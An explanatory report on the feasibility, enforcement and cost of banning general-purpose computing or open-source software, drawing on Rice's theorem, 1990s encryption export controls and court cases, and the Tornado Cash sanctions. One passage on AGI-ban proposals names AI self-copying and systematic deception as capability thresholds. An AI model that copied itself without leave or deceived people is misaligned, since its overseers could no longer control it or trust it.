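# Banning general-purpose computing or open-source software: feasibility, enforcement and cost

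## What would be banned, and the forms a ban could take

A general-purpose computer can run any program that its memory and speed allow, unlike a device built for one task. Open-source software has human-readable source code, published under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. Together they let a person with an ordinary laptop run, alter and share almost any program without asking permission. A ban on either would remove some of that freedom. Governments have previously restricted encryption software, advanced chips and tools for breaking copy protection. People mostly discuss a broad ban as something a government might attempt after a catastrophe, which here means an event that causes mass deaths or national-scale damage and that the public and the government blame on computers or software.

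### One machine for every job

The idea of a machine that can do any computing job is older than the electronic computer. *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936) described an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time. A finite table of rules uses the device's current state and the symbol under its head to determine which symbol to write, which way to move and which state comes next. A different table makes a different machine, such as one that adds numbers or one that prints the digits of pi.

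Turing saw that such a table is a string of symbols, so it can go on a tape like any other data. He then designed a single machine that reads the table of any other machine and carries it out. In the construction described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*, one stretch of tape holds the other machine's rules, and a second holds a running record of what that machine would be doing. The universal machine looks up the rule that matches the latest entry in the record, writes the next entry, and repeats. Andrew Hodges explains in the Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook's *Computable Numbers and the Turing Machine, 1936* that once a machine reaches a fixed and limited degree of complexity, it needs only more storage to do more laborious jobs.

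A phone is an everyday example of a general-purpose computer. The same chip can play a film, add up a tax return or help tune a guitar, depending on which program the owner runs.

Turing gave his theoretical machine unlimited tape and time, which no real machine has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore distinguishes what is computable in theory from what is computable in practice, since some computations would need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply. A law that limits a computer's size or speed leaves it able, in theory, to compute anything it could before, and works only by making the largest jobs impractical.

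### Every program except the forbidden ones

In a talk to the Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' conference, the science-fiction writer Cory Doctorow described a rule of thumb that usually works for legislators (*The Coming War on General Computation*, 2011). They don't regulate wheels to stop bank robbers from driving away, because nobody knows how to make a wheel that works for honest drivers but not for robbers. They can ban hands-free phones in cars, because a car without the phone is still a car. Legislators who think of programs as features will treat a computer like a car and ask for one that runs everything except the offending program.

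Doctorow compares the general-purpose computer to the wheel, which can't be made to work only for lawful uses. Nobody knows how to build a computer that runs every program except those that a law prohibits or that lose somebody money. He argues that the "appliances" manufacturers sell are complete computers with extra software that monitors what the owner runs and blocks some of it. His best example is Sony, which put software on six million audio CDs that detected and blocked attempts to read the sound files and hid itself from the computer's owner.

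He offers this as an observation about engineering, but it is close to a proven theorem. Henry Gordon Rice showed in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that no method can examine an arbitrary program and always determine correctly whether its behaviour has a given property, such as unscrambling copy-protected films. This holds for any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

The proof relies on Turing's earlier result that no method can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually finish or run for ever. A perfect detector of film-unscramblers would provide such a method. For any program A and any input, someone could write a new program, T, that runs A on that input, discards the result, and then unscrambles whatever film the user supplies. T is a film-unscrambler if A finishes, but if A runs for ever, T never reaches the second step and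 unscrambles nothing. Given the text of T, and without running it, the detector would therefore reveal whether A finishes. Since this works for every A and every input, a perfect detector cannot exist. The same argument applies to detectors of programs that perform other tasks.

Rice's theorem rules out only a detector that is right about every program. A detector could be right about most programs, or err on the safe side by rejecting any program it cannot clear. The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so exhaustive checking is possible in principle, but there are far too many states for it to be practical. A filter can still recognise one exact file, although a programmer can write the same behaviour in endlessly many ways.

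The most important limit on Doctorow's argument is that a device can block every program that is not on an approved list. The lock doesn't have to work out what a program does, only check whether an authority has signed the file. Doctorow knew this. He names code-signing among the ingredients of an appliance, and worries about start-up software that lets a PC load only signed operating systems. His argument holds for a machine that remains general-purpose in its owner's hands, but it would be wrong as a claim that governments cannot lock computers at all. An approved list also blocks every harmless program that nobody has reviewed, and reviewers can still make mistakes because Rice's theorem applies to their checking tools too.

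### Source code and model weights

Source code is the text programmers write, and anyone who has it can see how the program works, remove a safeguard, add a function and publish the altered version. An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes the weights, the numerical parameters produced by training, with or without the training code and data. People can run such a model on their own hardware and adjust it with further training. But they can learn little from the weights about how the model arrives at an answer, and they cannot rebuild it from scratch without the training code and data. Some developers also forbid certain uses in their licence terms, whereas open-source licences do not.

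Open-source software and open-weight AI models are both awkward to regulate because they are files that can be copied perfectly at almost no cost. A publisher who withdraws one does not remove the copies that others already hold. Most open-source programs run on ordinary computers, but the largest AI models need a lot of expensive hardware. Limits on hardware can therefore restrict the use of open-weight models while barely affecting ordinary source code.

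### Three forms of restriction

The first form is a cap on how much computing power a person or firm may hold. One version circulates among people who fear that AI could kill everyone. A commenter under Katalina (2025), *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares as proposing to forbid ownership of more than eight top-of-the-line AI chips. This limit is part of a wider treaty proposal. A cap avoids the problem posed by Rice's theorem because inspectors only have to count machines, not determine what they are running. For the same reason, it would prohibit a weather service from holding a hundred chips but would not stop a destructive program that runs on a laptop.

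A mandatory device lock restricts a machine to approved software or approved tasks. Doctorow gives radio as an early case. Regulators had assumed that a radio's properties are fixed when it leaves the factory, but with software-defined radio, new code can make a baby monitor interfere with air traffic control. The FCC, the American telecoms regulator, asked for comment on whether such radios should have to sit inside locked-down computers. A narrow law of this kind requires one type of device to block one type of task, while a broad one would require every PC to run only signed programs.

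Finally, a government can punish people for publishing, hosting or using certain code, without restricting the machines themselves. Copyright law took this approach after the World Intellectual Property Organization's treaty of 1996. According to Doctorow, the laws that followed made it illegal to extract the secret keys from a program that unlocks films or music, to tell others how to extract them, or to host the keys.

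That history also suggests that one form of ban soon tends to lead to another. People try to break a lock, so legislators add a penalty for breaking it, then another for describing the method once it leaks. Doctorow compares this to the old lady who swallowed a spider to catch a fly. A government that set out only to regulate devices could well be regulating speech a few years later.

### Defining the banned thing

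Katalina, a corporate lawyer, wrote against campaigners who would ban "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and define it as any AI that could lead to human extinction. If a system is illegal because of its outcome, a court can establish that it was illegal only after the outcome, and no court would exist after an extinction. If the ban is reworded to cover systems that *could* have this outcome, a prosecutor has to prove in advance how an untried system would behave, and there is no general test for that.

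The alternative is to prohibit something measurable at an earlier stage. Katalina's model is nuclear arms control, which uses thresholds of 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres. The plutonium and uranium figures are guides for inspectors rather than limits on what a state may own, but they still refer to something measurable, since an inspector can weigh plutonium. The post criticises the EU's AI Act, which bans companies from selling or using certain systems, such as those for social scoring, but lets them build those systems in-house. The Act relies mainly on fines, which are imposed once a system is in use.

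A threshold can be easy to measure and still miss the danger. Another commenter cites the American ban on assault weapons, which listed features such as magazines of more than ten rounds but left more powerful hunting rifles on sale. Katalina expects something similar with AI, with policymakers choosing computing power because it is easy to measure and company lawyers finding the gaps. The post proposes thresholds for capabilities instead, such as the ability to self-copy without help or to deceive systematically, though it offers these only as illustrations. Capabilities are closer to the danger, but they are properties of behaviour of the kind that no test can settle in general. That is probably why most proposals already count chips or training computation, as one reader pointed out in objection.

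### What would count as success

People who disagree about whether a ban would "work" often mean different things by the word. Some mean that it would stop everyone, even the most determined groups. Others mean that it would deter most people by making the banned thing too expensive or risky. Still others mean that it would remove the thing from lawful business, so that no shop sells it and no hospital or bank runs it, even if hobbyists and criminals still use it at home.

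Doctorow calls bans on particular programs "wholly ineffective" as prevention, meaning that they can't stop everyone. His history of floppy disks suggests that they may also fail to slow most people, which is more worrying for regulators. Breaking a disk's copy protection took an expert, but once networks spread, the expert could package the method in a small file for everybody else to download. Somebody who makes a physical weapon has to repeat the hard part each time, whereas with software one person can do it for everyone. Bans are more likely to affect lawful businesses, because companies have addresses, auditors and something to lose, and they tend to drop a product long before a court forces them to.

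Which test matters depends on the harm. A record company can tolerate some copying, so it gains a lot from slowing most people. If one copy of a program in the hands of one group could kill millions, slowing most people only delays the harm. Katalina rejects tax law as a model for this reason, roughly guessing that multinationals get away with maybe 80 percent of what they attempt, and society survives it. The exception is a dangerous thing that takes a vast and continuing industrial effort to make. The weaker test then comes close to the strict one, because driving the work out of lawful business may leave nobody able to pay for it.

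### Who wants limits, and why they wait on a catastrophe

The entertainment industry was the first large lobby for restrictions on what computers may do. Doctorow predicted that stronger lobbies would follow as computers moved into cars, aircraft, 3D printers and gene sequencers, and he conceded that some programs would frighten even him. Today the most sweeping demands come from people worried about AI. One campaign group, PauseAI, wants AI development halted at its current level of capability, according to Katalina.

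Advocates of free software and civil liberties oppose such bans. In *Cory Doctorow at 28c3*, Williamson (2012) endorsed Doctorow's talk for the Software Freedom Law Center, an American legal group that was then asking the Copyright Office to let people install any software they choose on their own devices. These critics fear spyware, censorship and the loss of control over machines that people's lives depend on, such as hearing aids and medical implants.

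Several legal scholars expected the decisive push for restrictions to come from a disaster. Zittrain, in *Position Statement*, predicted that after an Internet "9/11" (a metaphor he had doubts about) consumers would suddenly join publishers and governments in wanting PCs that are easier to regulate. *Futurists* (Fortt, 2008) reported that Lawrence Lessig, then at Stanford, predicted a major attack within ten years and a clampdown modelled on the Patriot Act, the surveillance law that followed the attacks of September 2001. Lessig said that Richard Clarke, a former counter-terrorism adviser, had told him a proposal was already prepared, but this is hearsay and the report cites no document. No such law had passed when the ten years ended in 2018. Lessig's better question, which bballou (2008), in *The Future of the ‘iPatriot Act’*, quotes from a book review, was whether civil libertarians had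 "even framed the right debate" before the event.

An early test of whether an alarming incident would lead to a lockdown came in November 1988, when a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a self-copying program that compromised an estimated five to ten percent of the roughly 60,000 computers on the Internet within a day. The response, as Zittrain recounts in *Cybersecurity and the Generative Dilemma* (2008), was a centre for coordinating emergency responses, appeals to programmers' ethics, and probation, community service and a $10,050 fine for Morris. The records of the discussion give no sign that anyone considered redesigning the network or the machines, which would have been far out of proportion to the threat as people then saw it. So an alarming incident is not enough to bring about a lockdown; it has to hurt people who don't work with computers. Zittrain also thought a lockdown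 could happen without any single disaster or any statute. In *The Future of the Internet* (2008), he expected ordinary users to start choosing locked devices if security kept getting worse.

AI has revived both sides of the argument. Tech Policy Press' *Cybersecurity Will Swallow Digital Policy in the AI Age* warns that governments have often used "security" as a convenient reason to extend their authority, but grants that AI does make attacks cheaper and less dependent on expertise. A supporter of strict limits, commenting on Katalina's post, doubts that political and military leaders can be won over yet, and thinks the chance may come "after the first terrifying near-miss".

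## Encryption software in the 1990s: export controls and the right to publish code

Encryption software was an early test of whether a government can control programs that anyone can copy. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s the US State Department classed strong encryption as a munition, alongside weapons, and required a licence to export it. Americans could use any encryption at home.

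The government worried that encryption would hinder its eavesdropping abroad. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Judge Betty Fletcher (1999) quoted a senior State Department official who said that the spread of encryption products would help foreign intelligence targets keep information from the United States. By the time of that case, "export" under the rules also included putting encryption code on any Internet site that a foreigner could reach, unless the publisher took precautions to keep foreigners out. An author who wanted to publish on the open Internet therefore needed a licence, even if all the intended readers were American.

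Officials judged encryption products largely by key length. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so an attacker who tries a billion keys a second needs about 18 minutes to try every 40-bit key, a little over two years for 56 bits, and about 38 million years for 80 bits. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) allowed a mass-market program with 40-bit keys to clear review in seven days. It required conditions or a case-by-case decision for anything much stronger.

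### PGP and the investigation of its author

In June 1991, Phil Zimmermann, a software engineer in Colorado, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. PGP uses public-key cryptography, in which each user has a public key that anyone can use to scramble a message and a private key that unscrambles it. This lets strangers write to each other securely without first meeting to agree on a secret.

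Zimmermann hurried to release PGP because a bill before the Senate included a non-binding resolution that makers of communications systems should give the government a way to read the traffic. In *Author's preface to the book*, Zimmermann (1995) explains that he gave PGP away so that it would already be in circulation if the government later tried to suppress it. The resolution failed soon afterwards. A government that announces a ban in advance can expect other programmers to release their software before the ban takes effect.

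Zimmermann (2001) recalls in *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary* that one friend posted PGP to Peacenet, a network that political activists all over the world could reach, and another posted it to Usenet, a system of public discussion groups, with the label "US only". PGP still spread abroad. Volunteers improved the program, and version 2.0 came out in September 1992 in ten foreign languages.

Federal prosecutors spent about three years investigating whether Zimmermann had broken the Arms Export Control Act. They dropped the case on 11 January 1996 without giving reasons, and according to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996), they warned people not to interpret the decision as a change of policy. As a result, no court ever ruled on whether putting PGP online was a crime. Zimmermann always maintained that he did not put it on the Internet himself. In *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary*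 (2021), he admits that he wanted PGP to spread worldwide but could not say so during the investigation because it would have helped prove intent. He also thinks the investigation made PGP more popular. He is not a neutral witness, but the case did bring the program a lot of press attention.

### Six thousand pages of code

The export rules treated a book differently from a disk, even if both held the same program. The State Department had already allowed the export of Bruce Schneier's *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook containing source code. In 1995, MIT Press published the whole source code of PGP as a book. Zimmermann expected the government to find it politically awkward to stop the export of a book sold in shops, and he pointed out that a reader could scan the pages back into a computer.

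In 1997, activists exported the code for the encryption software PGP as printed books. Hoffman, who worked at the company PGP had become, says in *The History of Code is Free Speech* (2020) that he and two lawyers came up with the idea of printing the new version in a typeface made for scanners. The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned* describes how a Norwegian privacy activist, Ståle Schumacher, and others bought the 12 volumes, which contained 6,000 pages of code, and took them to Norway to turn them back into software. They posted the result at the University of Oslo that August.

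Scanning the printed source code was meant to keep the export legal, but it wasn't needed to get the program abroad. A copy of the electronic version was already on a server in the Netherlands, presumably exported illegally. IEEE Cipher's *PGP 5.0 Source Code Exported* noted at the time that it was unclear whether any court had approved the printed route. The distinction between paper and disk achieved little, since a determined group needed only a few weeks of proofreading to get around it.

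### The Clipper chip

In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a way for Americans to have strong encryption while still letting the police listen in. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) announced the Clipper chip, a telephone component that would scramble calls. Each chip would have its own key, and two government agencies would each hold half of a copy, an arrangement called key escrow.

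Matt Blaze, a cryptographer who studied the Clipper system at AT&T Bell Laboratories, describes in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* how it let police listen to encrypted conversations. Before a conversation could begin, the two Clipper devices had to exchange a short block of data containing the conversation's key, encrypted with the chip's own key. Police with a wiretap order could obtain both halves of the chip's key, decrypt the block to get the conversation key, and listen. The encryption method, Skipjack, came from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, and used 80-bit keys.

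According to a chronology by EPIC, a privacy group, the White House adopted Clipper as a federal standard in February 1994 and named the Treasury and the standards agency NIST as the keyholders. Few private buyers wanted it. The scheme was voluntary, so criminals who knew that the police could unlock Clipper calls had good reason to use something else, and PGP was free. When asked whether it would restrict stronger products by law, the administration declined to promise either a ban or a right to unbreakable encryption.

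Because rival products remained legal, Clipper had to win customers, and it had serious drawbacks as a product. Its cipher, Skipjack, was secret, so only a few invited experts could check it. The system worked only in hardware, so downloadable programs could not use it. Foreign customers had little reason to buy a phone when two American agencies held its keys. Civil-liberties groups objected to the whole idea. In May 1994 Blaze reported a flaw in the protocol that would let a user keep the strong encryption while defeating the government's access. NIST (1994) replied that the technology still met its basic design objective and that no other available technology did.

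The administration then tried to get much the same access through export policy. Under the 1996 rules, companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to build or market "recoverable" ones. Officials with legal authority would be able to read data encrypted with the recoverable products without the user's knowledge. Companies had to renew their permission every six months by meeting agreed milestones. This gave the government more leverage than Clipper had, because a company that refused could lose foreign sales. But it worked only on companies that asked for permission. In 2000, the government stopped demanding such promises for most exports.

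### Bernstein's challenge

Daniel Bernstein was a doctoral student at Berkeley when he wrote Snuffle, a short encryption program, partly to show that the export rules made no sense. The rules covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn any input into a short output that can't be turned back into the input. Snuffle turns such a function into an encryption system. Bernstein left the hash function out of his code, so the program could not encrypt anything until someone supplied one.

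He asked the State Department whether he could publish. It told him he needed a licence for the code, for a set of instructions in English and even for his academic paper, and relented on the paper only after he sued. He argued that the licence requirement was a prior restraint, a government order or licensing rule that stops speech before publication rather than penalising it afterwards. American courts start with a heavy presumption against such rules, partly because a licensing system can hide abuses by the censor and partly because authors who need an official's goodwill begin to censor themselves.

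In May 1999, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled two to one for Bernstein. The judges first had to decide whether source code is expression. Fletcher reasoned that programmers write it for other people to read, since a computer cannot run it until a compiler, another program, translates it. Her opinion includes an example from Harold Abelson, a professor at MIT, of the "how to" knowledge that source code can record precisely. Knowing the definition of a square root is not enough to find one. An ancient method is to guess, divide the number by the guess, average the result with the guess, and repeat. For the square root of 10, a guess of 3 gives 3.167, and another round gives 3.162, which is correct to three decimal places.

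The government replied that code differs from a recipe because it can control a machine directly. Fletcher did not accept that speech loses its protection because it has a useful function. She pointed out that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and that this should not let the government license what people say aloud.

A licensing scheme for speech can be constitutional if it has strict safeguards. Under the Supreme Court's 1965 decision in *Freedman v. Maryland*, any delay must be short and fixed, courts must be able to review a refusal promptly, and the censor must go to court and bear the burden of proof. The encryption rules set a limit of 90 days but allowed officials to refer an application to the President, who had no deadline. They also barred judicial review of the final decision. The only test for granting a licence was whether the export was consistent with national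 security and foreign policy, which left officials almost complete discretion.

Fletcher stressed that the holding was narrow. The court did not hold that all software is expressive, and it did not decide how strictly courts should judge the rules apart from these defects. A government could read the decision as advice on drafting a better licensing law, with clear criteria, firm deadlines and access to a judge.

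Judge T.G. Nelson dissented. He saw encryption source code mainly as a tool for building an encryption machine, and thought that most people who obtain it want to use it rather than discuss it. Because the rules applied to encryption hardware as well as software, he thought they regulated conduct in general. He would have let Bernstein argue that the rules were unconstitutional as applied to his own academic work, but would not have struck them down for everyone. This disagreement still matters because people can use the same file either to learn from or as a finished tool.

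The panel's ruling stood for less than five months. On 30 September 1999, the circuit's chief judge withdrew the opinion and ordered a rehearing before a larger group of judges (Hug, 1999, *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*). The opinion is therefore not a binding precedent, although people often cite it as the case that established that code is speech.

### What Junger v. Daley established

The appeals ruling that stands came from the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, in a case brought by Peter Junger. Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website to show students how computers work. The Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs were subject to the export licensing rules. He could export a printed chapter of his textbook without a licence, but would need one for the electronic version if it contained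 the controlled code.

A district judge ruled against Junger, reasoning that the function of encryption code outweighs whatever it expresses. A unanimous appeals court reversed that decision in April 2000 in *Junger v. Daley* (Martin, 2000). Martin compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. He concluded that the First Amendment protects source code because it is a means of exchanging ideas about programming.

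That protection has limits. Martin left the question of what code does until a court weighs the government's reasons for regulating it. He discussed intermediate scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the harm is real and that the rule will reduce it "in a direct and material way". National security can outweigh free speech under this test. Martin sent the case back to the lower court because the record did not settle whether national security outweighed free speech here, and because the government had just rewritten the regulations.

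*Junger* therefore establishes, within one circuit, that the First Amendment protects source code as speech. It does not hold that the licensing rules were unconstitutional, or that Junger could challenge them on behalf of everyone. It also leaves open how a court would treat a compiled program, which hardly anyone reads, and whether AI model weights count as speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that code is speech but still upheld an order against posting certain code. *Junger* does not rule out banning a program, but a legislature would have to justify the ban with evidence.

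### How published code left the licensing system

The freedom to publish encryption code came mostly from officials' decisions, and later than many people assume. In late 1996, President Clinton moved non-military encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's control. The Commerce rules exempted other kinds of software if they were already public, but exempted encryption code only in print. Electronic encryption code stayed under control even when anyone could download it, and the department reserved the right to control printed code that was easy to scan. In *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products*, Clinton (1996) reasoned that the government must control encryption software because of what it can do, whatever information it also conveys.

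The main change came in January 2000, when the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revised U.S. Encryption Export Control Regulations* (2000) let anyone post open-source encryption code without a review, as long as they sent the bureau its web address or a copy. The bureau estimated that sending this notice would take five minutes. Posting code where anybody could download it no longer counted as knowingly sending it to a forbidden country. Companies could also sell products with any key length to private customers in most of the world, usually after a technical review.

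The government announced the new policy four months after Bernstein's victory, so the lawsuits may have pushed it in this direction. But the bureau explained the policy mainly in terms of trade. It promised American companies new opportunities abroad and protection if the European Union freed its own encryption exports.

Under today's general rule, set out in the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified software and technical information fall outside the Commerce Department's export rules once someone has made them available to the public with no restrictions on passing them on, for example on an open website. Encryption software has its own conditions. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 742.15 Encryption items*, public encryption source code is also exempt, and the publisher has to notify the government only if the code uses "non-standard cryptography", which roughly means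 methods that no recognised standards body has approved and nobody has published. The compiled version is also exempt if the matching source code meets these conditions.

BIS's guidance page *Encryption items not subject to the EAR* still describes the notice as if it applied to all public encryption code, but the regulation is narrower. The page also warns companies that a product is not exempt just because it contains open-source code.

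The exclusion for published material does not cover files that a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool can use directly to make a gun. These files stay under export control even if they are on a public website. This exception uses the same reasoning as Clinton's order, because it depends on what a machine can do with the file. Officials could amend the regulation to add a similar exception for another kind of software, and opponents would then have to challenge it in court with the questions from *Junger* still unanswered.

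### What the controls achieved

The controls failed to stop everyone, because anyone abroad who badly wanted strong encryption could get it for free. PGP was a worldwide standard for encrypted email by 1995, while its developer was still under investigation.

Export controls mainly affected companies and people who used whatever software came with their computer. Netscape, which made the leading web browser of the mid-1990s, offered a version with 128-bit keys in the United States and a 40-bit version abroad. Companies needed permission to export encryption, so they built weaker products or joined the government's key-recovery scheme. For most of the decade, this kept strong encryption out of many ordinary products sold outside North America, even though bookshops sold books explaining the same mathematics.

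The weaker products left security flaws in the Internet that lasted much longer than the policy. The export versions also used short keys, typically 512 bits, for the opening step in which a browser and a website agree on a secret. Keys for this step have to be longer because an attacker can use mathematical shortcuts that are much faster than trying every key. Many websites went on supporting the export settings for years after the law stopped requiring them. In 2015 researchers disclosed two flaws, FREAK and Logjam, that let an attacker sitting between a browser and a website force them to use the old 512-bit keys. By then, anybody with rented computers could break such a key. Website operators and browser makers share the blame, since the operators had 15 years to switch the settings off and FREAK also relied on mistakes in the browsers. But the settings existed only because of the export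 rules, and they left Americans as exposed as anyone else.

The export controls also hindered research and debate. Bernstein presented evidence that other academics had run into trouble over publishing their work, and Fletcher cited a report in which software companies said they had good reason to keep quiet about the licensing system while they depended on it.

Defenders of the controls can reply that the aim was always to delay the spread of strong encryption, and there is good evidence for this. Clinton's order kept the controls in force even where comparable products were available from other countries, which would make little sense if he expected to stop the spread completely. Robert Morris Sr., who had worked at the NSA, told Zimmermann in 2004 that the agency had worried about PGP because its source code would teach many people to write their own strong encryption. An agency with that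 worry benefits from each year in which few people have the skill and most foreign traffic remains easy to read.

By this measure the controls probably had some success, because many intelligence targets use the phone or browser they already have. But the most careful targets were also the most likely to seek out PGP. The amount of intelligence the delay produced is secret, so outsiders can see the policy's harms but have to take its benefits largely on trust. Clinton's order also kept the question of foreign availability out of the courts, on the ground that it would reveal classified information.

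## Sanctions on open-source software: Tornado Cash

In August 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a set of open-source programs that hide who paid whom on the Ethereum network. This put Tornado Cash on the Treasury's blacklist of people and organisations with whom Americans may not do business, such as terrorists, drug traffickers and companies that work for hostile governments. The Treasury had never before listed a financial program that runs without anyone holding the users' money. The sanctions prohibited Americans from using Tornado Cash at all, whereas the encryption rules of the 1990s restricted the export of code but let Americans use it freely at home.

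### How the mixer works

Ethereum is a public ledger of payments, and thousands of computers around the world keep identical copies of it. The ledger shows account addresses rather than names. But anyone who learns who owns an address can look up every payment that person has made or received through it.

Ethereum also stores small programs, called smart contracts, which run automatically when somebody sends them money or instructions. Judge Don Willett explains in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024) how Tornado Cash uses them to break the link between payer and payee. A user who wants to hide 100 ether, Ethereum's currency, sends it to a pool that accepts only deposits of exactly 100. The user keeps a secret code and later uses it to withdraw 100 ether to a new address. The withdrawal relies on a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that shows that the user made one of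 the deposits and has not yet withdrawn it, without revealing which one.

Observers see equal sums going into and out of the pool. If 1,000 people have money in it, the chance of correctly guessing which depositor made a withdrawal is one in a thousand, and if only one person does, there is no privacy. A government can therefore weaken a mixer by scaring off its users, even if it cannot shut the program down.

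Tornado Cash's developers, who included Roman Storm, Alexey Pertsev and Roman Semenov, put the first programs on Ethereum in 2019. They could update the pools at first, but in 2020 they permanently gave up that ability after a public ceremony with more than 1,100 participants. Nobody can now change, pause or delete the pools without changing Ethereum itself. The website and some optional programs stayed under human control. One of these programs is a register of "relayers", independent operators who pay the network's fee for a withdrawal in return for a share of the money withdrawn. Without a relayer, the user would have to send ether to the new address first, and that payment could reveal who they are.

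### The blacklist and GitHub

The Treasury's main concern was North Korea. In early 2022 the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking organisation, stole more than $600 million in cryptocurrency from the Ronin project and sent some of it through Tornado Cash. The Treasury said that criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through the mixer since 2019, although American prosecutors later put the figure at over $1 billion in their case against Storm. Other users had lawful reasons for secrecy. Tyler Almeida, one of the plaintiffs who challenged the sanctions, used it to donate to Ukraine because he feared that Russian hackers would trace the gift to him.

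The Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash's website, a donation address and 37 smart contracts. GitHub, which hosts most open-source projects, immediately took down the project's code and suspended its developers' accounts. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, reposted the code for teaching, with legal help from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. In September the Treasury clarified that Americans could still copy, publish and discuss the code as long as they did not use it for forbidden transactions. GitHub then restored it as read-only. For several weeks the sanctions had restricted publication of the code as well as its use, although the Treasury had not meant to ban publication.

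### How far use fell

Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of the sanctions in *Regulating Decentralized Systems*, a staff study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Because Ethereum's ledger is public, they could count every deposit and withdrawal in the ether pools from January 2020 to December 2023. They compared weekly averages before and after the sanctions announcement.

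Weekly deposits fell from 1,184 to 307 and weekly withdrawals from 1,093 to 341, a combined drop of 72 percent. The number of new addresses making deposits fell by about three-quarters. TORN, a token that lets its holders vote on changes to the project's optional features, lost 60 percent of its market value within days.

The comparison has no control group, such as a similar mixer that was not sanctioned, and cryptocurrency prices had slumped earlier in 2022, so some of the decline might have happened anyway. But the sanctions probably caused most of the decline, because use dropped sharply as soon as the Treasury announced them, and the price of TORN had been rising until the day before.

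The pools mostly refilled. After a rush of withdrawals in August 2022, people again deposited more than they withdrew, and three of the four ether pools held more on average after the sanctions than before. This comparison slightly overstates the recovery because the earlier period includes months when the pools were new, but Brownworth and colleagues also found that deposits climbed back to around their previous peaks. The fourth pool, the 100-ether pool, holds most of the money, and it held about 4,300 ether less on average after the sanctions. Someone hiding the proceeds of a huge theft needs a pool with many large deposits, so the sanctions may have hindered big launderers more than small users. Researchers cannot confirm this from the ledger because it does not show who is a criminal.

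### Why companies complied while the program kept running

American sanctions law can penalise a company for a forbidden transaction even if the company did not know it was breaking the rules. The main Tornado Cash websites went offline, and some exchanges, where people trade cryptocurrency for ordinary money, blocked transactions with the listed addresses. Circle, which issues a digital dollar called USDC, froze about $75,000 of it at those addresses. It could do so because it had built a freeze function into USDC, which ether does not have.

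Somebody also has to add each Ethereum transaction to the ledger. Firms called builders gather transactions into blocks. The network then picks a "proposer" at random from people who have put up a deposit, and the proposer chooses which builder's block to add. A builder can leave out Tornado Cash transactions, and a proposer can refuse blocks from builders who include them. Twelve builders made 79 percent of the blocks in the New York Fed's data.

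For the first year, several large builders kept including Tornado Cash transactions. In August 2023 a federal judge in Texas upheld the sanctions, and by the end of that month builders responsible for 89 percent of blocks had begun excluding the transactions. Yet the overall share of blocks containing them fell only slightly, because Titan Builder, which made about a tenth of all blocks, still accepted them. Ethereum adds a block roughly every 12 seconds, so a user who needed one of Titan's blocks would wait about two minutes on average.

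Proposers did not change their behaviour after the ruling. Liberty Street Economics' *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (2025), a summary by two of the study's authors, reports that the two largest proposers accounted for about 40 percent of blocks and kept accepting those with Tornado Cash transactions. Others never accepted any, which shows that refusing was practical. Blocks with these transactions paid 15 to 23 percent less in fees, so the proposers were not accepting them for the money. The authors conclude that they acted on principle. They reach this conclusion by ruling out other explanations, however, and some proposers may simply have believed that the sanctions did not apply to them.

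The mixer kept running because it needed only one willing builder and one willing proposer at a time. Brownworth and colleagues found that users cooperated with the sanctions more than builders and proposers did. They saw no sign of cooperation among the owners of the roughly 7,500 computers that keep copies of the ledger. To enforce the sanctions, these owners would have had to reject blocks that others accepted, splitting the ledger in two. The researchers measured cooperation rather than obedience to the law because the sanctions apply mainly to Americans and they could not tell where anyone lived.

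The sanctions cut Tornado Cash off from much lawful business and deterred most of its users, but they did not stop the North Korean hackers. As Willett noted, the hackers could still withdraw whatever they had put in.

### Why the court said the code was not property

Almeida and five other users sued the Treasury, with funding from Coinbase, a large American cryptocurrency exchange. This was the case that the Texas judge had rejected in August 2023. The users did not appeal the free-speech ruling, so the appeal did not revisit whether the Constitution protects source code. The appeal concerned the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets the President block "property" in which a foreigner has an interest. On 26 November 2024 a panel of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, ruled in the users' favour.

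Willett, who wrote the opinion, reasoned that property is something a person can own, and that an owner can normally keep others out. Nobody, including the developers who wrote the pools, can keep anyone out of them. The Treasury pointed out that its regulations define property to include contracts and services of any kind. Willett replied that a contract needs two parties, and a person who uses the pools deals only with code. The lower court had compared the pools to a vending machine, which makes a standing offer to anyone with coins, but a vending machine has an owner who can restock it, change the prices or unplug it. Willett also rejected the argument that the pools are a service, because a service involves human effort and the pools are only a tool.

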